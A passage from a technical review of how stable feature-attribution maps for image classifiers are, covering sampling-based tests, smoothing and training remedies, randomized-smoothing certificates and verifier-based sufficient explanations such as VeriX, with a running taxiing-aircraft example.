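Nobody can check every image within the radius. Most tests draw a few dozen random changes and report the largest difference they find. The 2026 benchmark *DocXEval* still estimates max-sensitivity by random sampling. If damaging changes are rare, this method gives a much lower figure than the true maximum.

*SAFARI* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) compares random sampling with a genetic algorithm. The algorithm starts with 1,000 altered copies of an image and favours those whose explanation maps have changed most. It mixes their pixels, adds random alterations and repeats the process for 500 rounds. Copies that change the predicted class get a negative score, so the algorithm tends to discard them. It needs only the images, predictions and maps, so it also works for methods such as LIME that have no usable gradient.

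With the same budget of 500,000 images, the algorithm found a max-sensitivity 2.4 times as high as random sampling did for handwritten digits, 8.5 times as high for CIFAR-10 and 17 times as high for photographs of faces.

Huang and colleagues also estimated how often a random change keeps the predicted class but reduces the correlation between the two maps to below 0.4. For ten handwritten digits, the probability was about 5 in a million, so a set of 50 random draws would include such a change only about once in 4,000 sets. The team used subset simulation, which breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, five steps with a probability of 0.1 each multiply to 0.00001. This method took 15,000 samples for the digits, while plain sampling would have needed about 11 million for the same precision.

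The probability of a severe change was about 45% for ten CIFAR-10 images, but typically around one in 120 million in another of the team's experiments, which used 100 images from the same dataset. A figure from a handful of images is therefore weak evidence of how often a map will fail in use.

Myana and colleagues made a similar comparison on six recent networks. They ran a gradient search from three starting points. If a change altered the prediction, they reduced it until the original class returned. For Integrated Gradients, the search found a max-sensitivity 1.8 to 3.7 times as high as 50 random draws did. It may have missed larger values, because it maximised the angle between the two maps rather than the distance that max-sensitivity measures. Any search gives only a lower bound on the worst case, and an upper bound requires a certificate, which the next section covers.

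LIME needs an additional control because its map can change when only the random seed changes. The Lipschitz estimate divides the difference between two maps by the difference between their images. Without a fixed seed, the difference between the maps does not shrink to zero as the images become more alike, so the ratio can grow without limit. Rerunning LIME on the unchanged image with different seeds shows how much of the difference between maps comes from the seed.

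### The Feature Attribution Stability Suite

*Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, a 2026 workshop paper by Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, applies the unchanged-prediction filter on a much larger scale. It tests four explanation methods on four network architectures and three datasets, using about 70,000 images in all. Each image underwent five changes: a 15-degree rotation, a 20-pixel sideways shift, a 50% increase in brightness, random noise and strong JPEG compression.

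For each pair with the same predicted class, they calculated the structural similarity of the two maps, the rank correlation of their values and the overlap of their 100 highest values. The overall score is the average of the three. These are the ImageNet results:

| Method | Structural similarity | Rank score | Top-100 overlap | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.31 | 0.72 |
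| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.46 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.33 |

GradientSHAP uses gradients to approximate Shapley values. An overlap of 0.06 means that the two Integrated Gradients maps shared about 11 of their 100 highest values, compared with about 48 for Grad-CAM.

The rank scores look better than they are because Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar rescaled the correlation, which usually runs from −1 to 1, to run from 0 to 1. Two unrelated maps therefore score 0.5. The score of 0.60 for Integrated Gradients corresponds to a correlation of only 0.21, and LIME's 0.58 to 0.16. A correlation of 0.16 gives little support for their conclusion that LIME preserves the relative ranking of features comparatively well.

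Grad-CAM also benefits from its coarse grid, because neighbouring pixels change together and small disturbances average out. A fairer comparison would first reduce the Integrated Gradients map to the same grid.

More seriously, for COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, the researchers replaced each network's output layer with a new one for 80 classes and apparently did not train it. For CIFAR-10, they kept the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They argue that this does not affect stability because both images pass through the same output layer. The comparison is consistent, but if the new layer was untrained, the COCO maps explain the largest of 80 essentially arbitrary numbers, so their stability is weak evidence about a trained network.

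On average, only 0.1% of shifted images passed the filter, and the rate never exceeded 0.6%, so the study provides very little evidence about shifts. Up to 94.4% of images kept their class after heavy noise, with a standard deviation of about 38 brightness levels out of 255, but no more than 11.7% did after JPEG compression. These rates are puzzling and may point to a fault in how the software processed the images.

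The formulas also compare the original and changed maps without first reversing the rotation. A point 80 pixels from the centre moves about 21 pixels in a 15-degree rotation, which is enough to eliminate the top-100 overlap of a finely detailed map even if the map rotated exactly with the image. Grad-CAM loses less overlap because its cells are 32 pixels wide on ResNet-50.

Some of the study's retention rates are inconsistent. The study reports an average of 63.3% for ImageNet across all networks and changes, but the highest rates for any combination of network and dataset were 88.1% for rotation, 0.6% for shifts, 9.0% for brightness, 94.4% for noise and 11.7% for compression. These maximums average about 41%, so no dataset could have averaged 63.3%.

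The list may have left out ImageNet, although according to its caption it covers all datasets. Even then, the smallest group could not have contained the reported 553 pairs, because 0.6% of even 40,000 images is only 240. In the text, Grad-CAM's ImageNet scores also range from 0.79 to 0.83 across networks, so they cannot average 0.72.

The ranking of Grad-CAM above Integrated Gradients is probably reliable. It held for all 12 combinations of dataset and network, and Daroya and colleagues found the same order when they measured consistency using trained networks and realigned maps. The low top-100 overlap for Integrated Gradients also agrees with earlier experiments in which random noise reshuffled the highest-scoring pixels. However, the size of the gap is unreliable, and so is the study's claim that geometric changes disturb maps more than changes in brightness or noise. That claim rests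 mainly on comparing noise with rotations that the study did not reverse. Reporting retention rates is worth copying because they revealed several of these problems.

### From still images to a control loop

Successive frames from a camera on a moving vehicle are related, and a test for a control loop has to compare their maps. Noh and Chan (2026), in *A Quantitative Evaluation Framework for Temporal Explainability in Echocardiographic Video Segmentation*, did this for ultrasound videos of the heart. They measured the correlation between successive Grad-CAM maps, the movement of each map's centre of mass and the overlap of the top 20% of values. Maps from the inner layers of their networks changed much more between frames than maps from layers near the output. Noh and Chan note that their measures cannot distinguish instability from a real change in what the network is processing.

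A driving simulator can help with this because it records the true motion. For a taxiing aircraft, the tester could calculate

D(a(xₜ₊₁), Wₜ a(xₜ))

where xₜ is the frame at time t, D the difference between two maps, and Wₜ a correction that moves the old map to match the camera's motion. The usual filter needs adjusting as well, because the position estimate should change when the aircraft moves. A pair should count only if the estimate changed by the same amount as the true position, within ε. Small errors could still add up. An estimate that drifts by one centimetre per frame would pass a two-centimetre tolerance every time and be a metre off after 100 frames, so the tester should also compare frames that are several seconds apart.

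Some sudden changes are correct. *Stability Under Scrutiny* (2025) describes a car whose planned path would hit a kerb hidden behind other vehicles. When the kerb comes into view, the plan changes to a right turn, and a faithful map should change too. To test this, a tester could switch on a shadow at a known frame and, if it affects the estimate, count the frames until the map shows it. A frozen or heavily smoothed map would score well on frame-to-frame similarity but fail this test.

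Video also shows how often maps jump and how long each jump lasts. At 30 frames per second, a camera records 108,000 frames an hour. If a severe jump were as likely in each frame as it is for handwritten digits, at 5 in a million, one would occur about every two hours. A one-frame jump is easy to filter out, but one that lasts a second could trigger an alarm.

Computation time also limits how stability can be tested. Integrated Gradients with 200 steps, at a millisecond per step, takes 0.2 seconds per map, during which the simulated Cessna travels a metre. Testing 50 random changes would take ten seconds per frame, so an engineer would have to run the test on recorded video. Recordings are adequate if a person only looks at the maps. If the maps influence steering or braking, a different map changes the frames that follow, so the test has to run with the vehicle in the loop.

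## Can explanations be made stable, and can stability be guaranteed?

The simplest way to steady a gradient map is to average it. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image many times, computes the gradient for each noisy copy and returns the mean:

a(x) = E[∇f(x + ε)]  with ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise on each pixel value. For the obstacle detector, which outputs the larger of two pixel values, the first pixel's average credit is Φ((x₁ − x₂)/(σ√2)), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With σ = 0.1, the map at (0.81, 0.80) is (0.53, 0.47). At (0.80, 0.81) it is (0.47, 0.53), whereas the plain gradient flips from (1, 0) to (0, 1).

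*Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) shows that SmoothGrad's average gradient over noisy copies of an input x is the ordinary gradient of a different model, whose output at x is the mean of f over those copies. More noise makes the map more stable, but it also makes this second model differ more from the one that controls the vehicle. For example, at the input (0.81, 0.50), a slight change to the second pixel has no effect on the detector, yet SmoothGrad gives that pixel about 1% of the credit when σ is 0.1 and 23% when σ is 0.3.

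### The price of smoothing

Ye and Farnia (2024), in *On the Trade-Off between Stability and Fidelity of Gaussian-Smoothed Saliency Maps*, proved an upper bound on instability that falls as σ grows, and an upper bound on the distance from the unsmoothed map that rises in proportion to σ. "Stability" here means agreement between networks trained on different data, not between slightly different images. In one experiment, they trained two ResNet-50 networks on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet pictures and compared their maps for the same test images. The gradient maps still had little in common after smoothing with σ at 15% of the pixel range, which raised their structural similarity from 0.163 to 0.227 and the overlap of their 500 highest-scoring pixels from 0.061 to 0.122.

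Their "fidelity" measures how close the smoothed map is to the unsmoothed one, which differs from faithfulness. If the unsmoothed map is misleading, a smoothed map that differs from it can be an improvement. At (0.81, 0.80), for example, the smoothed map assigns importance to both of the detector's pixels, as Shapley values do, while the plain gradient leaves one out.

The 2026 comparison by Myana and colleagues gives a less favourable picture. SmoothGrad had the lowest insertion score of six methods on all six networks in their main test. On ResNet-101, its max-sensitivity was 0.14, against 0.69 for Integrated Gradients, but its score on the relative measure, which corrects for the size of the numbers in the map, was more than three times as bad. (SmoothGrad averages plain gradients, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the noise.)

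Their own variant of Integrated Gradients needs no noisy copies. At each step from the baseline to the image, it divides the change in output among the pixels using the weights

wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/T) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/T)

where gᵢ is the gradient for pixel i and T a "temperature". A high temperature makes the weights nearly equal, so changes in the gradient hardly affect them. It also gives credit to pixels that the network ignores. Take a model with two input pixels that simply outputs the first. Its gradient is always (1, 0), but at the recommended temperature of 3 the second pixel still receives 42% of the credit. In the limit of very high temperatures, every pixel gets the same share whatever the network does.

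### Smoother activation functions

Another remedy is to smooth the kinks in the network. Dombrowski and colleagues replace each ReLU with softplus only while computing the explanation, and leave the predicting network unchanged. They found that β near 1 works well. The curvature bound described earlier explains why a small β helps. That bound rests on a result in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) that the second derivative of softplus never exceeds β/4.

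With β = 1, the obstacle detector's map is almost (0.50, 0.50) on both sides of the kink. But the softplus version of the detector outputs 0.69 for a completely black image, which is above the 0.5 threshold, so it would report an obstacle. The stable map therefore explains a model that makes a different prediction from the original detector. The mismatch is unusually large here because the detector's signals are small compared with the width of the smoothed kink. An engineer can check for it by comparing the two models' outputs.

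Training the network with smooth activations avoids the mismatch, but Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, note that replacing activations can reduce performance. Vision transformers already use a smooth activation, so the change would help them less. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that smoother networks also had better infidelity scores, which suggests that stability and faithfulness need not conflict. Part of that gain may arise because one number per pixel describes a smooth function better than a kinked one. If so, that part of the gain applies to explanations of the smoothed network and is not evidence about the original network.

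### Training for stable maps

Developers can also penalise unstable maps during training by minimising

prediction loss + λ · Ω

where Ω measures how much the map changes, or how sharply the network's gradient turns, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. According to Mehrpanah and colleagues, explicit penalties on curvature make training about four times as slow. They propose using a larger learning rate instead, which costs almost nothing. Under idealised assumptions, they proved that this leads to networks with lower curvature. The benefit often fails to carry over to maps made from attention weights. Larger learning rates allow a transformer's attention to concentrate on fewer patches, and an attacker can move concentrated attention further.

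Training a network to resist attacks on its labels may not be enough to make its maps stable. In *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019) attacked the maps of two handwritten-digit classifiers, one trained robustly and one trained ordinarily. The top pixels before and after the attack overlapped by 58.5% for the robust network and 57.3% for the ordinary one. Training against attacks on the map itself raised the overlap above 80%. Bansal and colleagues' robust networks, described earlier, had far more stable maps, but their test used random noise on photographs rather than a search for the most damaging change.

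In July 2026, Jiao and colleagues reported a method that penalises changes in the order of important image regions. For each training image, a search adds regions one at a time until they support the prediction with a score of 0.7. The training program then mirrors the image and applies a penalty if the mirrored regions rank in a different order. It skips images that the network classifies wrongly or with low confidence, and those whose explanation covers too much of the picture.

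On ImageNet-100, a set of 100 classes, this raised the stability score of the transformer ViT-B/16 from 0.14 to 0.27 and lowered accuracy from 93.60% to 93.32%. For the larger ViT-L/16, stability rose from 0.15 to 0.23 and accuracy fell by 0.27 percentage points. Two older methods that align gradient-based maps lowered ViT-B/16's accuracy by between 1.0 and 1.7 percentage points without improving its stability. One pass through the full ImageNet training set took 5.4 hours on a single processor, compared with 2.6 hours for ordinary training.

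The score measures how well the highlighted regions overlap before and after mirroring, with a deduction for large regions. Training also used mirroring, so the result is weak evidence of stability under noise, shadows or deliberate attacks. Some of the gain may come from the deduction, because the highlighted area on ImageNet shrank from 55% to 31% of the image. For a taxiing aircraft, mirroring would reverse the sign of the correct position estimate, so the method would need a different transformation.

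### The first certificates for noise-averaged maps

None of these remedies rules out a damaging change that the tester failed to find. A certificate does, within limits. The approach of Levine and colleagues relies on a property of averages over Gaussian noise. Let p(x) be the average, over noisy copies of x, of any score between 0 and 1. If the image changes by δ, then

Φ⁻¹(p(x + δ)) ≥ Φ⁻¹(p(x)) − ‖δ‖/σ

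where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ and ‖δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. This holds for any network, because the clouds of noisy copies around two nearby images largely overlap.

Two pixels can swap ranks only if one's average falls and the other's rises, so a large enough gap between their averages guarantees their order. Levine and colleagues used this to prove that at least i of a map's top K pixels remain in the top K after any change to the input up to a chosen size.

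The theorem guaranteed almost nothing when applied to a scaled version of SmoothGrad. With the usual 50 noisy copies, the sampling error is 0.395 in each direction, so two averages would have to differ by 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1 to be reliably told apart. With 8,192 copies the error falls to 0.031, but the guarantees were still too weak. The team therefore set the highest-scoring share of pixels in each noisy map to 1 and the rest to 0 before averaging, which produced useful guarantees for ImageNet pictures. Each guarantee is a single number for the whole image, so it might show that 60 of the top 100 pixels will stay in the top 100 without identifying them.

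### A certificate for each pixel

Anani and colleagues, in their 2025 work on pixel-level certificates, give the missing detail. Their procedure works with any attribution method:

1. Compute the map and mark each pixel 1 if it is in the top K% and 0 otherwise.
2. Repeat this for n noisy copies of the image.
3. For each pixel, find the more common mark and test whether its true probability exceeds a threshold τ.
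4. Certify the mark if the test succeeds, and abstain if it does not.

The guarantee covers every change to the image smaller than the certified radius

R = σΦ⁻¹(τ)

This follows from setting the probability in the inequality above to τ. A change of size R can lower Φ⁻¹(τ) no lower than zero, which corresponds to a probability of one half. Any smaller change leaves the probability above one half, so the more common mark stays the same.

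In the main experiments, σ = 0.15, τ = 0.75 and n = 100, with an error probability of α = 0.001. Since Φ⁻¹(0.75) = 0.674, the radius is 0.15 × 0.674 = 0.10. Suppose a pixel falls in the top K% in 97 of the 100 noisy maps. If it were the only pixel tested, 89 would be enough to conclude that the true probability exceeds 0.75. But the image has 50,176 pixels, and some could reach 89 by chance. A simple correction is to divide α by the number of pixels, which raises the requirement to 96. The pixel is therefore certified, but it would not be if it fell in the top K% in only 80 maps.

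A stricter threshold increases the radius but needs more samples. At τ = 0.95, every method's certification rate fell to zero because even 100 identical marks in 100 samples are not enough to certify a pixel. A pixel whose true probability is exactly 0.95 would produce that result with a probability of 0.6%, which is above the permitted 0.1%.

Anani and colleagues state in their theorem that the certified mark stays the same within the radius, but their argument supports the slightly weaker claim that the more common of the two marks stays the same. If a mark's probability is 0.76 for one image and 0.60 for a nearby one, it is still the more common mark, but the procedure abstains on the second image. Certified pixels could therefore disappear after a change within the radius if a runtime monitor recomputes the certificate for each frame.

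Abstaining can also hide evidence. In the obstacle detector at (0.81, 0.80), with K = 50% and the same noise, the gradient marks the first pixel in only 52% of the noisy copies. The procedure abstains on both pixels, although either is bright enough to trigger a report. It can certify them only if their brightness differs by more than 0.14.

### Results for 12 methods and five networks

Anani and colleagues tested 12 attribution methods on ResNet-18, Wide ResNet-50-2, ResNet-152, VGG-11 and ViT-B/16, though two of the methods did not run on ViT-B/16, which is a transformer. They used 100 ImageNet images that two of the networks had classified with high confidence, so the results may be better than for ambiguous scenes.

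For maps computed at the input pixels, RISE had the highest share of certified pixels, followed by layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score backwards through the network by fixed rules. Integrated Gradients had almost none. Most methods did better at the last layer with a spatial grid, where the maps are coarser. Larger radii, obtained by adding more noise, reduced the certified share for most methods.

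The team also joined four pictures of different classes into a grid and checked how many of the certified important pixels fell in the correct quarter. With K = 10%, RISE, LRP and occlusion scored almost perfectly. At the last layer, plain gradients and guided backpropagation had the highest certification rates on the convolutional networks but found the correct quarter no better than chance. Both methods produced nearly the same grid pattern for every image.

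When the team deleted the pixels certified in the patterned maps, ResNet-18's confidence still fell steeply. Anani and colleagues suggest that the grid pattern of the deletions itself disrupts the network. Because of this weakness in deletion tests, described earlier, a certified map can look faithful when it isn't.

The share of certified pixels can be misleading when K is small. If a program ignored the image and drew a new random map each time, each pixel would fall outside the top 10% with probability 0.90. That exceeds τ = 0.75, so with enough samples the procedure would certify every pixel as unimportant. The share certified as important is therefore more informative than the total.

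### What the certificate covers

The certificate applies to the marks that win the vote over noisy copies of the image, and these marks can differ from the map of the original image. The prediction could also change within the radius while the certified marks stay the same, so guaranteeing the prediction requires a separate proof.

The statistical confidence applies to each image separately. An error probability of 0.001 allows an average of up to 108 frames with a false certificate in an hour of video at 30 frames per second, although the actual number could be much lower. Reducing the error probability to one in a billion would require more noisy copies of each image.

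The radius is also very small in practice. With pixel values from 0 to 1, turning a single white pixel black is a change of size 1.73, which is 17 times the radius of 0.10. Changing colour values by one brightness level out of 255 stays within the radius only if no more than 650 of the picture's 150,528 values change. The random change of 8 levels at every pixel in Ghorbani and colleagues' experiment has a size of about 12 for a picture this large.

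Rain on the lens, a moved camera or a new shadow would usually change the image by far more than the radius. *Position* (2025), a critique of certified robustness, explains that this kind of guarantee concerns values added to the input. Any difference between two images can be written as such an addition, but even a one-pixel camera shift changes the values along every edge in the scene. A useful guarantee for camera movement would have to limit the angle or distance moved instead of the total change in brightness.

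The proof does not depend on what the network relied on. The procedure could therefore certify every pixel of an explanation that is the same image for every input. If a map always omits the aircraft's shadow, the procedure would certify that omission as stable.

*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) argues that existing certificates rely on heavily smoothed classifiers and are often too conservative. It uses sampling to obtain a probabilistic guarantee for any attribution method, and finds that mild smoothing gives a better balance between accuracy and stability. For a vehicle, such a guarantee does not establish whether the rare failures happen in harmless or dangerous scenes.

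### Computing time on a moving vehicle

At 30 frames per second, a new image arrives every 33 milliseconds. Myana and colleagues ran Integrated Gradients on ResNet-101 with a data-centre processor and measured 1.6 milliseconds per step, each step being one forward and one backward pass. That leaves time for about 20 steps between frames. The table uses this speed to estimate how long the certificates would take to compute and how far the simulated Cessna would taxi in that time.

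| Certified map | Passes | Time | Distance at 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, 100 noisy copies | 100 | 0.16 s | 0.8 m |
| Levine and colleagues' map, 8,192 copies | 8,192 | 13 s | 65 m |
| Integrated Gradients, 200 steps, 100 copies | 20,000 | 32 s | 160 m |
| RISE, 6,000 masks, 100 copies | 600,000 | up to 16 min | up to 4.8 km |

The RISE figure is an upper estimate because RISE needs no backward passes. LRP should take about as long as the gradient, which makes it the more practical of the two methods that performed best in the certification experiments, but its certificate would still be about five frames late. Running several processors in parallel could eliminate this delay, but not the delay for RISE.

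*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reduces the certification step for predictions from 1,950 passes to one. It calibrates a fast check on sample images so that, on average, the check wrongly approves at most a chosen share of future inputs. The check certified 56% of ImageNet images, compared with 70% for the full procedure. The guarantee does not cover attribution maps, and because it holds only on average, the errors could all fall on one kind of scene, such as a runway at dusk. It also assumes that the calibration images resemble those the system will meet, which may not be true at a new airport.

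Certifying gradient maps for 10,000 frames of recorded video would take about 26 minutes at the speed above, and certifying Integrated Gradients maps for the same frames would take almost four days.

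## Can a verifier prove which inputs a prediction depends on?

The certificates in the last section guarantee that an explanation stays the same, but not that it describes the network correctly. A neural network verifier can prove statements about the network itself. Given a trained network, a set of inputs and a property such as "the label stays the same", it tries to prove that the property holds for every input in the set, or to find an input that violates it. *VERIX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) used a verifier to find a sufficient set of pixels for a single image.

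### What the proof covers

Their system, VeriX, needs two limits. One, ε, is the largest permitted change to any pixel, and the other, δ, is the largest permitted change in the output. (Earlier sections used ε for the tolerance on the output.) Let A be a set of pixels in the image x, and B all the other pixels. A is a robust explanation if

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ δ  for every x′ that equals x on A and differs from x by at most ε at each pixel of B

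For a classifier, f is the predicted class and δ is zero. Wu and colleagues call a robust explanation optimal if every pixel in A is necessary, meaning that for each one, some change of at most ε to that pixel and the pixels of B moves the output by more than δ.

The obstacle detector from earlier reports an obstacle when the brighter of its two pixels exceeds 0.5. At (0.81, 0.80) with ε = 0.4, it reports an obstacle as long as either pixel keeps its value, however the other changes. If both change, they can fall to 0.41 and 0.40, and the detector no longer reports an obstacle. Each pixel alone is therefore an optimal explanation.

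### Building the set one pixel at a time

VeriX visits the pixels in a chosen order. At each one, the verifier checks whether the prediction could change if this pixel and all those already in B vary by up to ε while the rest keep their values. If the verifier proves that it could not, the pixel joins B. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the pixel joins A. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with an input of nine features:

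| Features that may change | Result of the check | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proof | 1 is irrelevant |
| 1, 2 | Proof | 2 is irrelevant |
| 1, 2, 3 | Proof | 3 is irrelevant |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | Counterexample | 4 joins the explanation |
| 1, 2, 3, 5 | Counterexample | 5 joins the explanation |
| 1, 2, 3, 6 | Proof | 6 is irrelevant |
| 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 | Proof | 7 is irrelevant |
| 1, 2, 3, 6, 7, 8 | Counterexample | 8 joins the explanation |
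| 1, 2, 3, 6, 7, 9 | Proof | 9 is irrelevant |

The explanation consists of features 4, 5 and 8. Each failed check also produces a counterfactual, an input near the original that gets a different prediction. In the counterfactual for feature 4, only features 1 to 4 can differ from the original. The verifier had already proved that changing only the first three cannot change the prediction, so feature 4 must have changed too. But the prediction may change only when feature 4 changes together with some of the other three, so the counterfactual does not show that feature 4 matters on its own.

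Checking each pixel separately would be quicker but wrong, because both pixels of the obstacle detector would be judged irrelevant and the explanation would be empty. More generally, *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) notes that two features can be individually irrelevant but critical together. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) describes the sequential procedure from the other direction, starting with every feature in the explanation and removing one at a time.

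The checks take a lot of computation. If each ReLU in a network is fixed as on or off, the output is a linear function of the pixels and is easy to analyse. A complete verifier, which always reaches an answer given enough time, splits the problem into such cases and uses bounds on the output to rule out many of them at once. A network with 20 ReLUs has up to about a million on-off patterns, and each additional ReLU can double the number.

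### The taxiing network

Wu and colleagues applied VeriX to a small version of TaxiNet with 30 ReLUs, which estimated the distance from the centreline using greyscale images of 27 by 54 pixels. They set ε to 5% of the brightness range, or about 13 levels out of 255. As a person would expect, the explanations included the centreline and a more distant line. They also included the bottom middle of the image, even where it contained no marking. According to Wu and colleagues, the network has to detect the absence of the centreline as well as its presence.

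The same pattern appears in handwritten digits. Part of the black background belongs to the explanation of a "2", because white pixels there could turn it into a "0" or a "3". Integrated Gradients with a black baseline would give all those pixels an attribution of zero.

Wu and colleagues' proof holds only if the pixels in the explanation keep their exact values. A change in the weather alters those pixels too, so the proof does not support their conclusion that modest changes, such as different brightness in different weather, will not compromise taxiing. They also describe the permitted shift in the position estimate only as "an acceptable discrepancy", so it cannot be compared with Boeing's limit of 1.5 metres.

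A proof that the estimate hardly changes also doesn't show that the estimate was accurate to begin with. The network's average error on the test set was 0.82 metres. In the six frames for which Wu and colleagues show explanations, the error was between 0.02 and 0.20 metres, so these examples don't show which inputs the network uses when it is badly wrong.

The VeriX paper compares complete verification with DeepPoly, a faster, incomplete method, on digits and traffic signs but not on the taxiing images. DeepPoly only computes bounds on the network's output. When these bounds are too loose to settle the check on a pixel, VeriX includes that pixel in the explanation. The explanation is still sufficient but may contain unnecessary pixels.

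| Images | ε | Verification | Pixels in explanation | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 784 pixels | 5% | Complete | 181 | 175 s |
| Digits, 784 pixels | 5% | Incomplete | 331 | 106 s |
| Traffic signs, 1,024 pixels | 0.5% | Complete | 357 | 854 s |
| Traffic signs, 1,024 pixels | 0.5% | Incomplete | 385 | 858 s |

For digits, the incomplete method saved 39% of the time but nearly doubled the size of the explanation. It saved no time for traffic signs, where ε was only about one brightness level and bounds alone were usually enough to settle a check.

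For taxiing images, Wu and colleagues report only times for complete verification, with ε = 3%. An explanation took 115 seconds for a network with two layers of ten ReLUs, 387 seconds with two layers of thirty, and almost two and a half hours for a small convolutional network. Even in 115 seconds, the simulated Cessna would have taxied more than half a kilometre.

### Why there is more than one answer

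The explanation depends on ε. For one handwritten "0", every pixel was irrelevant at ε = 1%, so the explanation was empty. As ε grew, the explanation included more pixels. An empty explanation is reassuring because no change of that size to any part of the image can alter the prediction, but someone who sees a blank map could easily conclude that the network had ignored the image.

"Irrelevant" therefore means irrelevant to the prediction under changes of up to ε. A shadow usually darkens a runway by much more than 5%, so VeriX could correctly label the pixels under it as irrelevant even if the shadow shifts the position estimate by a metre.

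The explanation also depends on which output is being explained. With ε = 0.1, the obstacle detector's label has an empty explanation at (0.81, 0.80). The explanation for the score, with δ = 0.05, contains both pixels, since brightening either by 0.1 raises the score by more than 0.05.

The explanation also depends on the order in which VeriX visits the pixels. In the obstacle detector with ε = 0.4, VeriX marks the first pixel it visits as irrelevant and returns the other as the explanation. Minimal sets can also differ in size, as in an example from Boumazouza and colleagues where one feature is sufficient alone and two others are sufficient together. Finding the smallest minimal set is usually too slow for images.

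VeriX processes pixels from least to most sensitive, measuring sensitivity by changing one pixel at a time and recording the output. For digits, this gave explanations of 181 pixels on average, compared with 294 for a random order. Which minimal set VeriX finds therefore depends on a form of occlusion, which has no guarantee and is poor at detecting redundant evidence. Boumazouza and colleagues point out that this is circular, because choosing a good order requires knowing which features are important, and the explanation is meant to find that out.

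The proof therefore shows that the chosen pixels are enough to determine the prediction, but not that the other pixels played no part. If two runway markings each determine the position estimate, VeriX may include one and label the other irrelevant, even though the network uses both.

The definition does provide some stability. If a classifier's image changes by at most r, and only at irrelevant pixels, the old set is also sufficient for the new image under further changes to those pixels of up to ε − r, because the combined change is at most ε. The definition gives no such guarantee once a pixel in the explanation changes, and sensor noise changes nearly every pixel. VeriX may also choose a different set for the new image because the sensitivities, and therefore the order in which it visits pixels, can change.

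The Anchors method looks for a looser kind of sufficient set and offers no such proof. Wu and colleagues kept the region Anchors chose on a "keep right" sign and replaced the background. The network then classified the sign as "yield" with 99.92% confidence. When they tried 1,000 backgrounds per image, only 15 of 100 traffic-sign explanations preserved the prediction with all of them. They list VeriX's robustness as 100%, but the comparison is unequal because VeriX's proof for traffic signs covers brightness changes of 0.5%, whereas the Anchors test used backgrounds taken from other pictures.

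### Testing many pixels at once

Later methods save time by checking groups of pixels. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced VeriX+, which first checks whether half the pixels can be declared irrelevant together and, if that fails, splits the group in two. This cut the time to explain digit predictions by 90%. Checking pixels in a better order, based on how far each one can move the output within ε, made traffic-sign explanations 38% smaller. The paper also found that explanation size helps identify wrong predictions and unfamiliar images, so it could be useful for a runtime monitor if it could be computed fast enough.

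Splitting groups helps only when many pixels are irrelevant. If every pixel belongs to the explanation, VeriX+ needs about one and a half times as many checks as there are pixels.

Boumazouza and colleagues, some of whom work at Airbus, avoid visiting pixels in sequence for most of the search. Their method computes a linear bound on the network's output, and from it the most that each pixel could contribute to changing the prediction. It can then free any group whose contributions add up to less than the available margin. For the obstacle detector, one valid bound is

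max(x₁, x₂) ≥ ½x₁ + ½x₂

At (0.81, 0.80) the right-hand side is 0.805, which is 0.305 above the threshold. With ε = 0.4, each pixel can reduce this margin by at most 0.2. One pixel can therefore vary, but two could reduce the margin by 0.4, so the method frees only one. This is correct, although the bound doesn't determine which pixel to free.

A loose bound leaves unnecessary pixels in the explanation, so Boumazouza and colleagues test the remaining pixels one at a time and can run VeriX+ as an optional last step. They report the first explanations of this kind for a ResNet on CIFAR-10, a network too large for exact methods.

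Successive checks also usually differ in only a few pixels. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) uses this similarity to find sufficient sets for traffic signs. If the search runs out of time, it returns the smallest sufficient set found so far.

### When the verifier runs out of time

For large networks, many checks end without an answer, and the ordinary definition of optimality then has little practical use. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, define optimality relative to a particular verifier and its time limit. Their explanations sort the pixels into three groups:

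- invariants, which the verifier has proved can all vary together without changing the prediction
- counterfactuals, for which it found a change that alters the prediction
- unknowns, for which it reached no answer

The main difference is that VeriX fixes an unknown pixel at its original value for the rest of the search, while De Palma and colleagues let it keep varying in later checks, which makes counterexamples easier to find.

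A small network with nine inputs illustrates this. Under the ordinary definition, the verifier proved that features 1 to 5 and 8 could vary, found a counterexample for feature 6, and ran out of time on features 7 and 9, so the explanation was 6, 7 and 9. When feature 7 could keep varying, the verifier also found counterexamples for 8 and 9. The new explanation was 6, 7, 8 and 9, with only feature 7 unknown.

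De Palma and colleagues rank the counterfactual features above the unknown ones in importance. Feature 8 is a reason to doubt this ranking. The first search proved that it could vary safely while feature 7 was fixed, so its counterfactual depends on changing feature 7, which they rank lower. The guarantee also requires both the counterfactual and the unknown features to stay fixed. Highlighting only the counterfactual features would give a smaller, clearer set, but nobody has proved that set sufficient.

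The FaVeX algorithm makes three changes to the search. It stops checking pixels in groups after the first failure on a single pixel, because long runs of irrelevant pixels are then unlikely. It reuses the way the verifier divided up the previous problem. It also looks for a counterexample by starting from the previous near miss and changing only the newly added pixel.

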